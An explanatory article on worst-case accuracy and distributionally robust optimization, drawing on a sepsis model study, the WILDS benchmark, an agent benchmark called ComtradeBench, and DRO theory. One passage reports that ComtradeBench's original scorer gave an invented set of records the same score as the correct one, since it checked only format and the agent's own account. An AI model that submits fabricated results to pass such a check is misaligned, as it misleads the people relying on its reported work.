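The four scores also don't describe a single fixed model, because every system had adjusted the model to its own records before switching it on. The researchers therefore could not say how the unadjusted version would perform, and the 0.82 is the lowest result for Epic's product after local adjustment. Such adjustment can greatly affect performance. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUC rose from 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at new sites to 0.75 after local refitting.

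Sepsis was also harder to predict in some of the four systems than in others. At Michigan, 39 per cent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72 per cent at Emory. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be harder to predict, and Michigan's site is a specialist centre that treats complicated cases. Michigan's low score may therefore be due more to its patients than to any flaw that a better model could fix.

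On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. This made the comparison less even, because it removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases in Michigan but only 10 per cent at Emory. If these cases counted as missed, the share of cases caught would fall from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent in Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory.

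The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction, because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the same Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model's AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score. Wong and colleagues found a similar drop. When they counted every score over the whole stay, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72 at Michigan and from 0.90 to 0.76 at Emory, which put Emory below Oregon's 0.79. The lowest AUC among several published studies might therefore reflect the strictest counting method instead of the hospital where the model performs worst.

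According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025. The four health systems in the study contain nine hospitals, six of which belong to Emory and share a single score. The second version could perform worse at any of those six than at Michigan without the published figures showing it.

### What the WILDS benchmark reports

The ten WILDS datasets cover several of the other settings. Koh and colleagues chose a measure for each dataset with advice from specialists in its field, and only three of the ten measures report the lowest score across environments. The F1 score in the first row of the table is higher when a model finds more of a species' appearances and raises fewer false alarms about it.

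| Task | Environments | Figure reported | A minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras | F1 score, averaged over species, at new cameras | No |
| Find tumours on tissue slides | Hospitals | Accuracy at one new hospital | No |
| Identify a genetic treatment from cell images | Laboratory batches | Average accuracy on new batches | No |
| Predict the properties of molecules | Molecular frameworks | Average precision on new frameworks | No |
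| Find heads of wheat | Photography sessions | Accuracy averaged over sessions in new countries | No |
| Detect toxic comments | Identities mentioned | Lowest accuracy among 16 groups | Yes |
| Classify land use | Regions and years | Lowest accuracy among 5 regions in later years | Yes |
| Estimate village wealth | Countries, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations in new countries | Yes |
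| Predict the star rating of a review | Reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Nearly |
| Complete computer code | Code repositories | Accuracy on names of classes and methods in new repositories | No |

The tumour result is the accuracy at a single hospital, although it is often grouped with worst-case results. The model reached 93.2 per cent on new slides from its training hospitals and 70.3 per cent at the test hospital. With only one test hospital, the minimum and the mean are the same. Koh and colleagues warn developers against tuning their methods to that hospital, because results can vary a lot between hospitals.

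The product-review figure is the tenth-percentile accuracy across reviewers, so a tenth of them have an accuracy at or below it. With so many reviewers, the minimum would depend on whoever happened to have the least typical handful of reviews. The developer of a consumer product can use the tenth percentile to learn how well the model works for a substantial unlucky minority, but it sets no lower limit on accuracy within that minority.

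For three of the datasets, Koh and colleagues give an average that can stand beside the low-end figure, all for ordinary ERM training:

| | Average accuracy (%) | Low-end accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 92.2 | 56.0 (worst group) |
| Land use, images from the training years | 59.7 | 58.3 (worst region) |
| Land use, images from later years | 53.0 | 32.3 (worst region) |
| Product reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 (10th percentile) |

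These gaps show that models can do much worse in new or rare environments, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where it did. They left out several realistic datasets where models did not do much worse.

### Satellite images and driving

Governments and aid organisations use land-use maps to track deforestation, plan relief and estimate where people live. The regions with the fewest labelled images are often those where such maps would be most useful. In the land-use test, the model scored 69.1 per cent in Africa on new images from the training years, up to 2013, which was higher than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, it scored 32.3 per cent in Africa and between 55 and 59 per cent in the other regions. A shortage of African training images alone does not seem to explain the low later score,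 because the model did well in Africa on the earlier images and showed no similar drop in Oceania, which also had few training images.

To find out how much of the drop came from the change over time, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images, half of them from the later period. Its accuracy in the worst region on later images was 48.6 per cent, 16 points higher than the original model's, so the later images were not simply too hard. The researchers suggest that African infrastructure may have changed more over those years, and they note that the mix of building types in the African images differs greatly from the mix elsewhere. A tester who had checked the regions in 2013 would have found almost no gap between average and worst-region accuracy, because the weakness appeared only when the test combined a change of region with a change of date.

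One test of models that estimate wealth from satellite images measures the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth in villages across 23 African countries. Urban areas are richer than rural ones in all of these countries, so a model could achieve a fairly high overall correlation just by distinguishing the two. That would be little help to an agency deciding which of two rural districts is poorer. Koh and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation separately for urban and rural villages and report the lower one. It was 0.45 in countries absent from the training data, compared with 0.60 when the training data included some villages from those countries.

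Rare conditions matter in driving, but the one driving test in this work showed no substantial drop in performance across users, weather, times or places. Koh and colleagues used BDD100K, a public collection of road scenes, and tested how well a model identified which kinds of object were present in each image. Earlier studies had found drops on the same collection when the model had to locate or outline each object, and separate work had found that pedestrian detectors did worse on people with darker skin. Koh and colleagues suspect that these harder tasks suffer more when conditions change. A self-driving car must locate pedestrians, so high worst-case accuracy on the easier task is weak evidence that the car would be safe.

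### Toxic comments

Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments among far more text than their staff could read. A classifier can learn to associate abuse with any mention of a group that abusive comments often target, and then flag harmless comments about that group. To test for this, Koh and colleagues used a public collection of comments on online articles, labelled by crowdworkers. They grouped comments by which of eight identities they mentioned, such as female, Muslim or Black, and split each group into toxic and harmless comments, making 16 overlapping groups.

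Because the groups are split by label, a classifier that approves every comment scores zero on eight of them, so it cannot appear accurate by flagging nothing, as the silent sepsis program did. Without the split, two identities could also have the same accuracy even though the model wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses abuse about the other. The ordinary classifier was right on 92.2 per cent of all comments, but on only 57.4 per cent of the toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam.

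A single minimum over these groups mixes two different harms, missing toxic comments and wrongly flagging harmless ones. Koh and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier to balance its losses on toxic and harmless comments. Its lowest group accuracy was 69.2 per cent, on toxic comments that mention Christians. It also wrongly flagged about 28 per cent of the harmless comments that mention Black people, compared with about 7 per cent of those that mention Christians. This disparity in wrongly flagged comments prompted the test, but the minimum is for a different group and a different kind of error. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats the two errors as equally bad, and a website might well weigh them differently.

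The researchers add that accuracy may be low for some groups because people disagree more over which comments about those groups are toxic, but there were too few comments per group to check this. They could check something similar in records of pedestrians whom the New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, where a model predicts whether the person had one. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90 per cent of the stops. Training separate models on the groups with the lowest accuracy didn't help, and the researchers concluded that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. The low worst-case accuracy was therefore a sign of bad data about a majority, so the usual remedy of collecting more examples of a neglected minority did not apply.

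### Prompts, languages and random seeds

A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so its testers have to decide what counts as an environment. Languages are a natural choice. Koh and colleagues describe them as groups that the training data represent very unequally. The lowest accuracy over languages means the same thing as the lowest over regions, because each language has its own speakers, who will keep using it.

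Prompt wordings are less like hospitals, because the same questions can be asked under every wording. Suppose a tester writes two instructions for the same 100 questions, and the model gets 80 right under each but misses a different 20 each time. Its worst-case accuracy, with wordings as the environments, is 80 per cent, but it answers only 60 questions correctly under both. The lower figure takes the worst wording for each question separately, which makes it closer to accuracy under attack. A developer who writes one fixed instruction into a product needs only the accuracy under that instruction. If members of the public write their own prompts, they will use wordings that nobody tested.

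In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, the agent must download every page of a set of trade records from a simulated service, remove duplicates and summary rows, retry when the service fails, and submit the cleaned records. A seed, the number fed to the random generator, determines the records and the service failures, so anyone can recreate the same episode. They ran eight models on five tasks with ten seeds each. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted.

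They report the lowest score over the tested seeds as "an estimate of the deployment floor". They also report conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average score over the worst fifth of runs, and the share of runs that score at least 0.9.

| Model | Mean | Lowest | Average of worst fifth | Runs at 0.9 or above (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.720 | 72 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 60 |

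The two means are almost equal. The smaller Claude model has a much higher minimum, but GPT-5 produces a nearly perfect result more often. GPT-5's minimum of 0.00 was also rare. Its ten worst runs average 0.720, which adds up to 7.2, and no run can score above 1, so only one or two of its fifty runs can have scored zero.

GPT-4o has the same reported minimum as GPT-5, but for a different reason. On the task with duplicate records, it tended to begin with a page number that was off by one. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the task 30 times, GPT-4o succeeded in all 14 runs in which it tried another page number and failed in the other 16. A user could expect this failure about half the time, but the minimum doesn't reflect that frequency.

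The reasons for using the minimum across hospitals also don't apply to seeds. Arjovsky's main reason for using the maximum risk was that people seldom know how often each environment will occur, but a tester knows this exactly for seeds because the generator draws them. An average over seeds is therefore a sound estimate of how an agent will do on further episodes from the same generator. The coverage argument doesn't apply either, because a seed doesn't correspond to a group of people. And each seed's score comes from one run, whereas a hospital's accuracy is an average over thousands of scans, so the minimum over seeds is closer to a worst single case than to a worst environment. It can still help a developer find a failure worth investigating, as it did with GPT-4o's page numbers.

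Agents normally run inside a scaffold, a program that handles some of the work around the model, and their worst-case scores can depend on it. The scaffold originally supplied with ComtradeBench retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. With that scaffold, all seven models tested on the duplicates task got a perfect F1 on all five seeds. When the models had to do the same work themselves, GPT-4o averaged 0.400 and Llama-3.3-70B got nothing right. Zhang and colleagues reasonably removed the scaffold to compare the models' own abilities, but a company that kept it would have a much higher worst-case score. On τ-bench, another agent benchmark, changing only the scaffold changed one model's score by up to 0.267, although with 15 tasks per combination the differences were not statistically significant.

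All of these results come from one kind of artificial task, and Zhang and colleagues have not shown that the same models would be the least reliable on other tasks.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act classifies many systems that inform medical decisions as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions should also, where appropriate, describe performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. Neither article requires providers to report the lowest accuracy across sites. These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports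 that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

American rules also focus on subgroups. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI recommended that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a 2024 federal rule on health software that requires decision-support tools to show clinicians their inputs, logic and performance by subgroup. They also note that the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for quantitative evidence but prescribes no measures or thresholds.

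Results by demographic subgroup can miss differences between hospitals. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group, but the model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems. A manufacturer could therefore report similar results across demographic groups for a product that worked much less well in specialist centres.

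Bellibatlu and colleagues propose RISED to supply the missing thresholds. It is a set of tests for a medical model before release, covering reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability. Reliability means that the model's output stays the same when a hospital records the same facts in a different format. Inclusivity compares AUC and calibration (how well predicted risks match actual disease rates) between demographic groups. Sensitivity measures how many decisions change when a hospital moves the alert threshold. Equity compares predictions with an independent measure of medical need, and deployability covers speed and the consistency of the model's explanations. For most of these, the software calculates a confidence interval and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The equity result is only diagnostic.

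On 99,492 records of diabetes patients from American hospitals, a model passed the reliability test easily but had a gap of 0.262 in AUC between demographic groups. Moving the threshold changed up to 49.1 per cent of its decisions. An average AUC would have revealed neither problem. But the gap alone doesn't show how low the worse group's score is. The two scores could be 0.95 and 0.69, or 0.77 and 0.51, and in the second case the model is nearly useless for the worse group. A hospital would want to see the lowest score as well as the gap, with both broken down by site and by type of patient.

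### When high stakes justify the minimum

High stakes favour choosing a model by its worst-case accuracy when harm grows faster than the number of errors, as it does if radiologists stop trusting a tool that is often wrong. People who recommend worst-case accuracy often cite the harm errors do, but the size of that harm doesn't by itself settle the choice between models A and B. If every wrong diagnosis does the same harm, doubling it doubles the expected harm from both models, so the break-even share stays at 33 per cent.

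It also matters whether somebody can catch the errors. If a second reader at hospital 5 spots nine out of ten of A's mistakes there, the 32 errors in every 100 scans fall to about 3, and A passes the 80 per cent standard it had failed. Such checks often work for only one type of error. A nurse who looks at each patient flagged for sepsis can dismiss a false alarm, though this takes time, but nothing prompts her to look at a patient the model has missed. Automatic checks can also fail. ComtradeBench's original scorer examined the format of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave an invented set of records the same score, 0.987, as the correct set.

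A model can pass its doubtful cases to a person, as websites can do with comments. But Koh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jones and others, which found that letting a classifier abstain when unsure can make accuracy on minority groups even worse. If the model is confident in its mistakes about a group, it won't pass those cases to a person.

The third consideration is whether the developer can keep the model out of the environment where it fails. If the supplier of model A tests it at each hospital before installation and refuses to install it at hospital 5, its minimum accuracy across the other four is 94 per cent, compared with 86 for model B. Model A is then better by either measure. Wong and colleagues' advice to validate the sepsis model locally allows this kind of exclusion, since a hospital that gets a poor result can leave the alerts off. A hospital that has tested the model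 locally should also give its own result more weight than the lowest score among four other health systems.

Excluding an environment is harder for a mapping project meant to serve Africa, or for a website that can't reject every comment about religion. Exclusion also fails when nobody notices that the environment has changed. For example, the land-use model's accuracy in Africa was high in the training years but less than half as high a few years later.

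## How is the metric related to distributionally robust optimization?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of choosing a model, or making any other decision, when nobody knows exactly which probability distribution future data will follow. The chooser lists the distributions that seem possible, which together form the uncertainty set, and finds each model's highest expected loss over that set. She then picks the model for which this highest loss is lowest. For models $f$, an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ and a loss function $\ell$, the objective is

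$$\min_{f} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

The supremum, written "sup", is the highest value over the set, or the limit the values approach if none is highest. When the uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the tested environments, a model's worst-case accuracy is one minus this supremum under 0-1 loss. Other uncertainty sets give other measures, some of which rank models in the same order as average accuracy.

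### From stock control to machine learning

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the approach to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf about a newsvendor who must order copies before she knows how many customers will come. She knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand but not its distribution. Each unsold copy costs her $d$ and each missed sale costs her $m$. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) sets out Scarf's solution. Over all distributions with that mean and variance, the highest expected cost of ordering $q$ copies is

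$$d(q-\mu) + (m+d)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\mu-q)^2} + (\mu - q)}{2},$$

which is lowest at $q = \mu + \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{m/d} - \sqrt{d/m}\right)$.

If demand averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold copy, the newsvendor should order 57 or 58 copies. The worst distribution for that order has only two outcomes: an 80 per cent chance of 45 customers and a 20 per cent chance of 70. Demand at a real newsstand is very unlikely to look like that. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) quotes a complaint by Wang, Glynn and Ye that the worst-case distribution in DRO is often unrealistic, with Scarf's two-point demand as their example.

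Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined by these two numbers always includes some that plentiful data would rule out. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this led Aharon Ben-Tal and others in 2013 to build the set around past data instead. Their set contains every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the data's own distribution. At a radius of zero, the set contains only that distribution, and DRO becomes ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM). Later researchers measured the distance in other ways, and machine learning researchers adopted several of the resulting sets.

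In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) distinguish two uses of such sets. Some researchers shrink the radius as the dataset grows, because they only want protection against an unlucky sample. Hu and colleagues keep the radius fixed, because they expect the data to change between training and use. Worst-case accuracy across hospitals is similar to the fixed-radius approach. A larger sample from hospital 5 would give a more precise estimate of model A's accuracy there, currently 68 per cent, but would not bring it closer to the scores at the other hospitals.

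Robust optimization in its original sense is older than DRO and minimises the loss in the worst single outcome instead of the worst distribution. Kuhn and colleagues note that this can be too conservative in practice. It would be useless for classifiers, because the worst single outcome is one misclassified patient, so a model with one error in a million would score the same as a model that was always wrong.

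### Why the worst mixture is a single hospital

Suppose a health service uses one model in all five hospitals but doesn't know what share of future patients each will have. Call the shares $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_5$. None is negative, and they add up to 1. Each choice of shares defines a mixture $Q$. Drawing a patient from $Q$ means first picking a hospital according to the shares and then picking one of its patients at random. The chance that the model labels this patient's scan correctly is therefore a weighted average of its accuracies at the five hospitals:

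$$\text{accuracy}^{Q}(f) = \sum_{e} \lambda_e\, \text{accuracy}^{e}(f) \;\geq\; \min_{e}\, \text{accuracy}^{e}(f).$$

The inequality holds because every accuracy in the sum is at least as high as the minimum, and a weighted average of such numbers can't fall below it. One mixture reaches the minimum exactly, the one that sends every patient to the worst hospital. So no mixture is worse than the worst single hospital, and

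$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R^{Q}(f) = \max_e R^e(f) = 1 - \text{worst-case accuracy}(f).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) reach the same result in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They observe that a linear function of the shares is highest at a corner of the set of possible shares, where one group has all the weight. They train models on this objective with groups instead of hospitals, a method known as group DRO.

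Five measurements thus give a lower limit on accuracy for infinitely many patient populations. If hospitals 4 and 5 merged, with equal numbers of patients from each, model A would score 81 per cent in the merged hospital. No merger or transfer of ordinary patients could lower its accuracy below 68 per cent. Choosing between A and B by worst-case accuracy is also a small case of DRO, with only two models to choose from.

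The limit holds only if the mix of patients within each hospital stays the same while its share of the total changes. It did not hold for the land-use model in WILDS. The model's accuracy on later images from Africa was lower than its accuracy on earlier images from any region, so no reweighting of the earlier regions could have given an accuracy that low.

The derivation also requires a measure that is an average over individual cases, as accuracy is but the area under the curve (AUC) is not. In the pneumonia study, pairs of patients from different hospital systems raised the pooled AUC, but such pairs can also lower it. Suppose a model gives every sick patient at one hospital a score of 0.4 and every healthy patient 0.3, while at another hospital it gives 0.9 and 0.8. Its AUC is 1 at each hospital. If both hospitals have the same numbers of sick and healthy patients, a quarter of the pairs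 in the pooled data match a sick patient who scored 0.4 with a healthy one who scored 0.8, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. The AUC for a mixture of hospitals can therefore be lower than the lowest AUC at any one of them. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the lowest AUC among the four health systems was 0.82, but the AUC for patients pooled from all four could have been lower.

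### Limiting how far the mix can shift

The set of all mixtures includes the extreme case in which every patient comes from hospital 5. Someone who finds this implausible can use a smaller set, such as the one Hu and colleagues propose, which limits how far each group's share may move from its present value. They also suggest using the highest 0-1 risk over this set to evaluate classifiers as well as to train them.

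One of their limits uses the Pearson divergence. For each hospital, divide its new share by its old one, subtract 1, and square the result. The average of these squares, weighted by the old shares, must not exceed a number $\delta$. For moderate values of $\delta$, the highest risk is

$$R(f) + \sqrt{\delta}\;\sqrt{\sum_e p_e \big(R^e(f) - R(f)\big)^2},$$

where $p_e$ is the present share of hospital $e$ and $R(f)$ is the risk under the present mix. The second square root is the standard deviation of the risk across hospitals, so a model loses marks for uneven performance in proportion to how much change the user wants to allow for.

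With equal shares, A's error rate averages 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 11.0 points, and B's averages 13 with a standard deviation of 1.8. A's highest risk is lower than B's as long as $\delta$ is below about 0.1. At that value, A's worst permitted mix puts about a third of the patients in hospital 5, close to the break-even share of 33 per cent found earlier. Once $\delta$ reaches 4, the set contains every mixture of the five hospitals, and the measure becomes one minus worst-case accuracy.

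A report could give this figure for an intermediate $\delta$ instead of the mean or the minimum. This would avoid Harsanyi's objection that maximin ignores how unlikely the worst event is. Unlike the minimum, though, it would require readers to agree on a value for $\delta$, and few people have an intuition for Pearson divergences.

### When the set has no groups

Hospital labels are sometimes missing, and the patients a model serves badly may belong to a group that nobody recorded. An analyst might therefore compute the highest error rate in any part of the population that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the patients. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. CVaR is one of the "coherent" risk measures and came to machine learning from finance. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, under a mild technical condition, any coherent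 risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of distributions, so minimising it is a form of DRO.

For accuracy, CVaR turns out to add almost nothing. The worst group of a given size takes in misclassified patients first and fills any remaining places with correctly classified ones. If a model's overall error rate is $\varepsilon$, the error rate in this group is

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right).$$

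A model with an error rate of 5 per cent thus has an error rate of 25 per cent in its worst fifth of cases and 100 per cent in its worst twentieth. The only property of the model in the formula is its average error. A model with a lower average error never does worse on this measure than one with a higher average error, though they tie when both reach 100 per cent.

Whether model A or model B ranks higher in the worst case depends on the hospital labels. Suppose each hospital has 200 patients. A makes 100 errors, 64 of them at hospital 5, and B makes 130 errors, 32 of them at hospital 5. If the worst fifth has to be a whole hospital, it is hospital 5 for both models, so B ranks higher, with 32 errors to A's 64. If the worst fifth can be any 200 patients, it includes all 100 of A's errors and all 130 of B's, so A ranks higher, as it does on the mean.

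CVaR is more informative when scores have more than two values. In ComtradeBench, GPT-5 had a slightly higher mean score than Claude-Haiku-4.5 but a lower average over its worst fifth of runs. If the researchers had recorded only whether each run scored at least 0.9, the two models would have had the same average over their worst fifth, because each scored below 0.9 in more than a fifth of its runs.

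Hu and colleagues proved that the same problem affects a large class of uncertainty sets. An f-divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from the training distribution $P$ by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right)\right], \qquad f(1) = 0.$$

The function $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. Here they apply to individual cases instead of hospitals. The uncertainty set is a "ball" containing every distribution whose divergence from $P$ is at most $\delta$. Under 0-1 loss, a model whose highest risk over the ball is below 1 has a lower highest risk than another model exactly when its ordinary risk is lower. If its highest risk is 1, every model with an equal or higher ordinary risk also has a highest risk of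 1. Arjovsky restates the theorem in his thesis without this exception for ties.

The proof relies on the 0-1 loss taking only two values. An adversary who reweights the patients to maximize the model's error rate gains nothing by treating two misclassified patients differently, because both have the same loss. The adversary therefore raises the weight of all the errors equally and lowers the weight of everything else. The highest error rate this can produce depends only on the original error rate $\varepsilon$. For the Pearson divergence, it is $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$, up to a limit of 1.

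The table shows the highest error rate, in per cent, of each of the two models over each of these sets, with equal numbers of patients at the five hospitals.

| Uncertainty set | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present mix of patients only | 10 | 13 | A |
| Shifts between hospitals, $\delta = 0.5$ | 17.8 | 14.3 | B |
| Every mixture of the hospitals | 32 | 16 | B |
| Shifts between individual patients, $\delta = 0.5$ | 31.2 | 36.8 | A |
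| Any fifth of the patients | 50 | 65 | A |
| Any tenth of the patients | 100 | 100 | Tie |

Letting each patient's weight vary separately gives larger sets than the corresponding sets of hospital mixtures, but the worst case over them can't reveal the weakness that makes hospital 5 a concern. Hu and colleagues conclude that the user has to specify which cases will become more or less common together. They recommend grouping data by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection, since cases collected in the same situation are likely to "share the same destiny". Grouping by place gives the same list of hospitals as before.

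They tested this on eight datasets with simple linear models. They made twelve comparisons, some using the labels themselves as groups and others using subcategories of the labels. DRO with groups had the lowest worst-case error over the permitted shifts in eleven comparisons and tied with ERM in the twelfth. On Adult, a census dataset, it reduced worst-case error from 30.4 to 19.1 per cent, while average error rose from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent. DRO without groups had a higher worst-case error than ERM in nine of the twelve. The researchers evaluated the methods on the shifts that the grouped method had trained for, so the comparison favours that method and doesn't test shifts that cut across the chosen groups.

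### Sets that move the data

All the sets so far change how often each case occurs but not the cases themselves. A divergence ball around the data from four hospitals includes only distributions over scans that those hospitals could have produced. If hospital 5 has a scanner that leaves a distinctive mark on every image, its data lie outside every such ball, however large.

A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that contain new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Arjovsky uses this distance to describe adversarial attacks. If an attacker can move each image by at most $\epsilon$, the distribution of altered images is within a Wasserstein distance of $\epsilon$ from the original distribution.

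The theorem of Hu and colleagues doesn't apply to these sets, because the worst-case error rate now depends on how close inputs are to the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. Suppose two models each misclassify 5 of 100 scans, and an adversary may move the scans by a total distance of 1. If the first model has 20 correctly classified scans at a distance of 0.1 from its boundary, the adversary can push 10 of them across and raise the error rate to 15 per cent. If the second model's nearest correctly classified scan is at a distance of 1, the adversary can push only that one across, and the error rate rises to 6 per cent.

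Wasserstein balls suit small disturbances, such as noise or slight blur, better than the differences between environments that motivate most reports of worst-case accuracy. Arjovsky points out that a picture of a cow on a beach is very far, pixel by pixel, from a picture of a cow on grass. A ball large enough to contain the beach pictures would also contain many images that don't look like anything, and might well include changes that turn a cow into a camel. A list of real environments can include large changes without these impossible ones, but it covers only the changes that somebody has collected.

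### Extrapolating with negative weights

Ordinary mixtures can't show a model doing worse than it did in its worst tested environment. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues go further by letting some of the weights fall below zero. The weights must still add up to 1, and none may be lower than a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. With $m$ environments, the highest weighted risk is

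$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e} R^e(f).$$

The formula comes from giving every environment the lowest permitted weight and then adding all the remaining weight to the worst one. At $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, it equals the ordinary highest risk, which for the five hospitals is 32 per cent for model A and 16 per cent for model B. At $\lambda_{\min} = -0.1$, these figures rise to 43 and 17.5 per cent. A's rises much more because its error rates vary more between hospitals.

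The colour and shape models for Colored MNIST show why negative weights can help. Colour agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, so the colour model has error rates of 20 and 10 per cent. The shape model has an error rate of 25 per cent in both, so every ordinary mixture of the two environments favours the colour model. With a weight of 8 on the first environment and $-7$ on the second, the weighted agreement between colour and label is $8 \times 80 - 7 \times 90 = 10$ per cent, which matches the environment where the colour clue reverses. The colour model's weighted error is $8 \times 20 - 7 \times 10 = 90$ per cent, the same as its error in that environment, while the shape model's remains 25 per cent.

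The tester has to decide how far to extrapolate, though. In this example, the colour model has the higher extrapolated risk only if the limit is below $-0.5$, and the data from the two environments can't determine whether the limit should be $-0.1$ or $-7$. Negative weights also don't always describe a possible population. At a limit of $-1$, model A's extrapolated error rate is 142 per cent. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted combination may assign negative probabilities to some inputs, and call the result a quasiprobability distribution. An extrapolated risk is a useful warning about uneven performance, but a report shouldn't present it as an accuracy that a hospital might see.

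For training, they found it simpler and more stable to penalise the variance of the risks across environments. On Colored MNIST, with training environments like those above and the colour clue reversed in the test, this method reached 68.7 per cent accuracy, against 22.3 for group DRO and 17.1 for ERM. The highest achievable accuracy without colour was 75 per cent. Some of these results came from settings tuned on the test data, which a developer wouldn't have for an unknown environment. In the DomainBed collection of tests, when the researchers chose settings using only the training environments, the advantage disappeared. The variance penalty averaged 52.1 per cent on Colored MNIST and ERM 52.0, and the two were also close on three collections of ordinary images.

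The method also has a weakness when some environments are harder than others. If hospital 5's scans are so blurred that no model could read them well, a model can equalise the risks only by doing worse at the other four. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between a model that has learned too little and data that are noisy.

### A goal and a method

Arjovsky separates distributional robustness, which is a goal, from robust optimization, which is a method. The goal is to keep the highest risk low across all the environments a model might encounter. The method minimises the highest risk across the training environments, because those are the only ones the developer has. It was designed to achieve the goal, but Arjovsky argues that other methods sometimes do so better.

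He gives an example in which two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are used to predict $Y$. $X_1$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and $X_2$ equals $\beta Y$ plus more noise of variance 1. The link between $X_1$ and $Y$ never changes, but $X_2$ is a spurious clue because $\beta$ changes between environments. The developer has two training environments, with $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$.

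Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. The rule $X_2/15$ has an error of about 0.23 in both training environments, so a developer who minimises the worse of the two training errors will prefer it to $X_1$. But in an environment with $\beta = -200$, its error is about 411. The error of any linear rule that gives weight to $X_2$ grows without limit as $|\beta|$ increases.

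A theorem in the thesis explains why the method fails here. Under certain smoothness conditions, the model that minimises the highest training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with no negative weights, meaning that small adjustments to the model bring no first-order improvement in that average. Robust optimization thus resembles ERM with a better choice of weights. It interpolates between the training environments, and since $X_2$ predicts $Y$ very well in both of them, no such weighting would lead the developer to discard it. The evidence that $X_2$ is unreliable is that its relation to $Y$ differs between the two environments. Arjovsky's own proposal, invariant risk minimization, is meant to find features whose relation to the label stays the same.

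A developer can calculate worst-case accuracy for any model, whatever its training objective, and a model trained by ERM or by looking for invariant features may have a higher minimum than one trained by DRO. A high minimum over the training environments shows that the training method worked on those environments, but it would not have exposed the rule $X_2/15$.

### Accuracy and the training loss

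Even when the training and test environments are the same, DRO usually optimises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy rather than worst-case accuracy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Developers use a smooth substitute because the 0-1 loss is flat except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so a training algorithm can't use it to determine which small adjustment would help.

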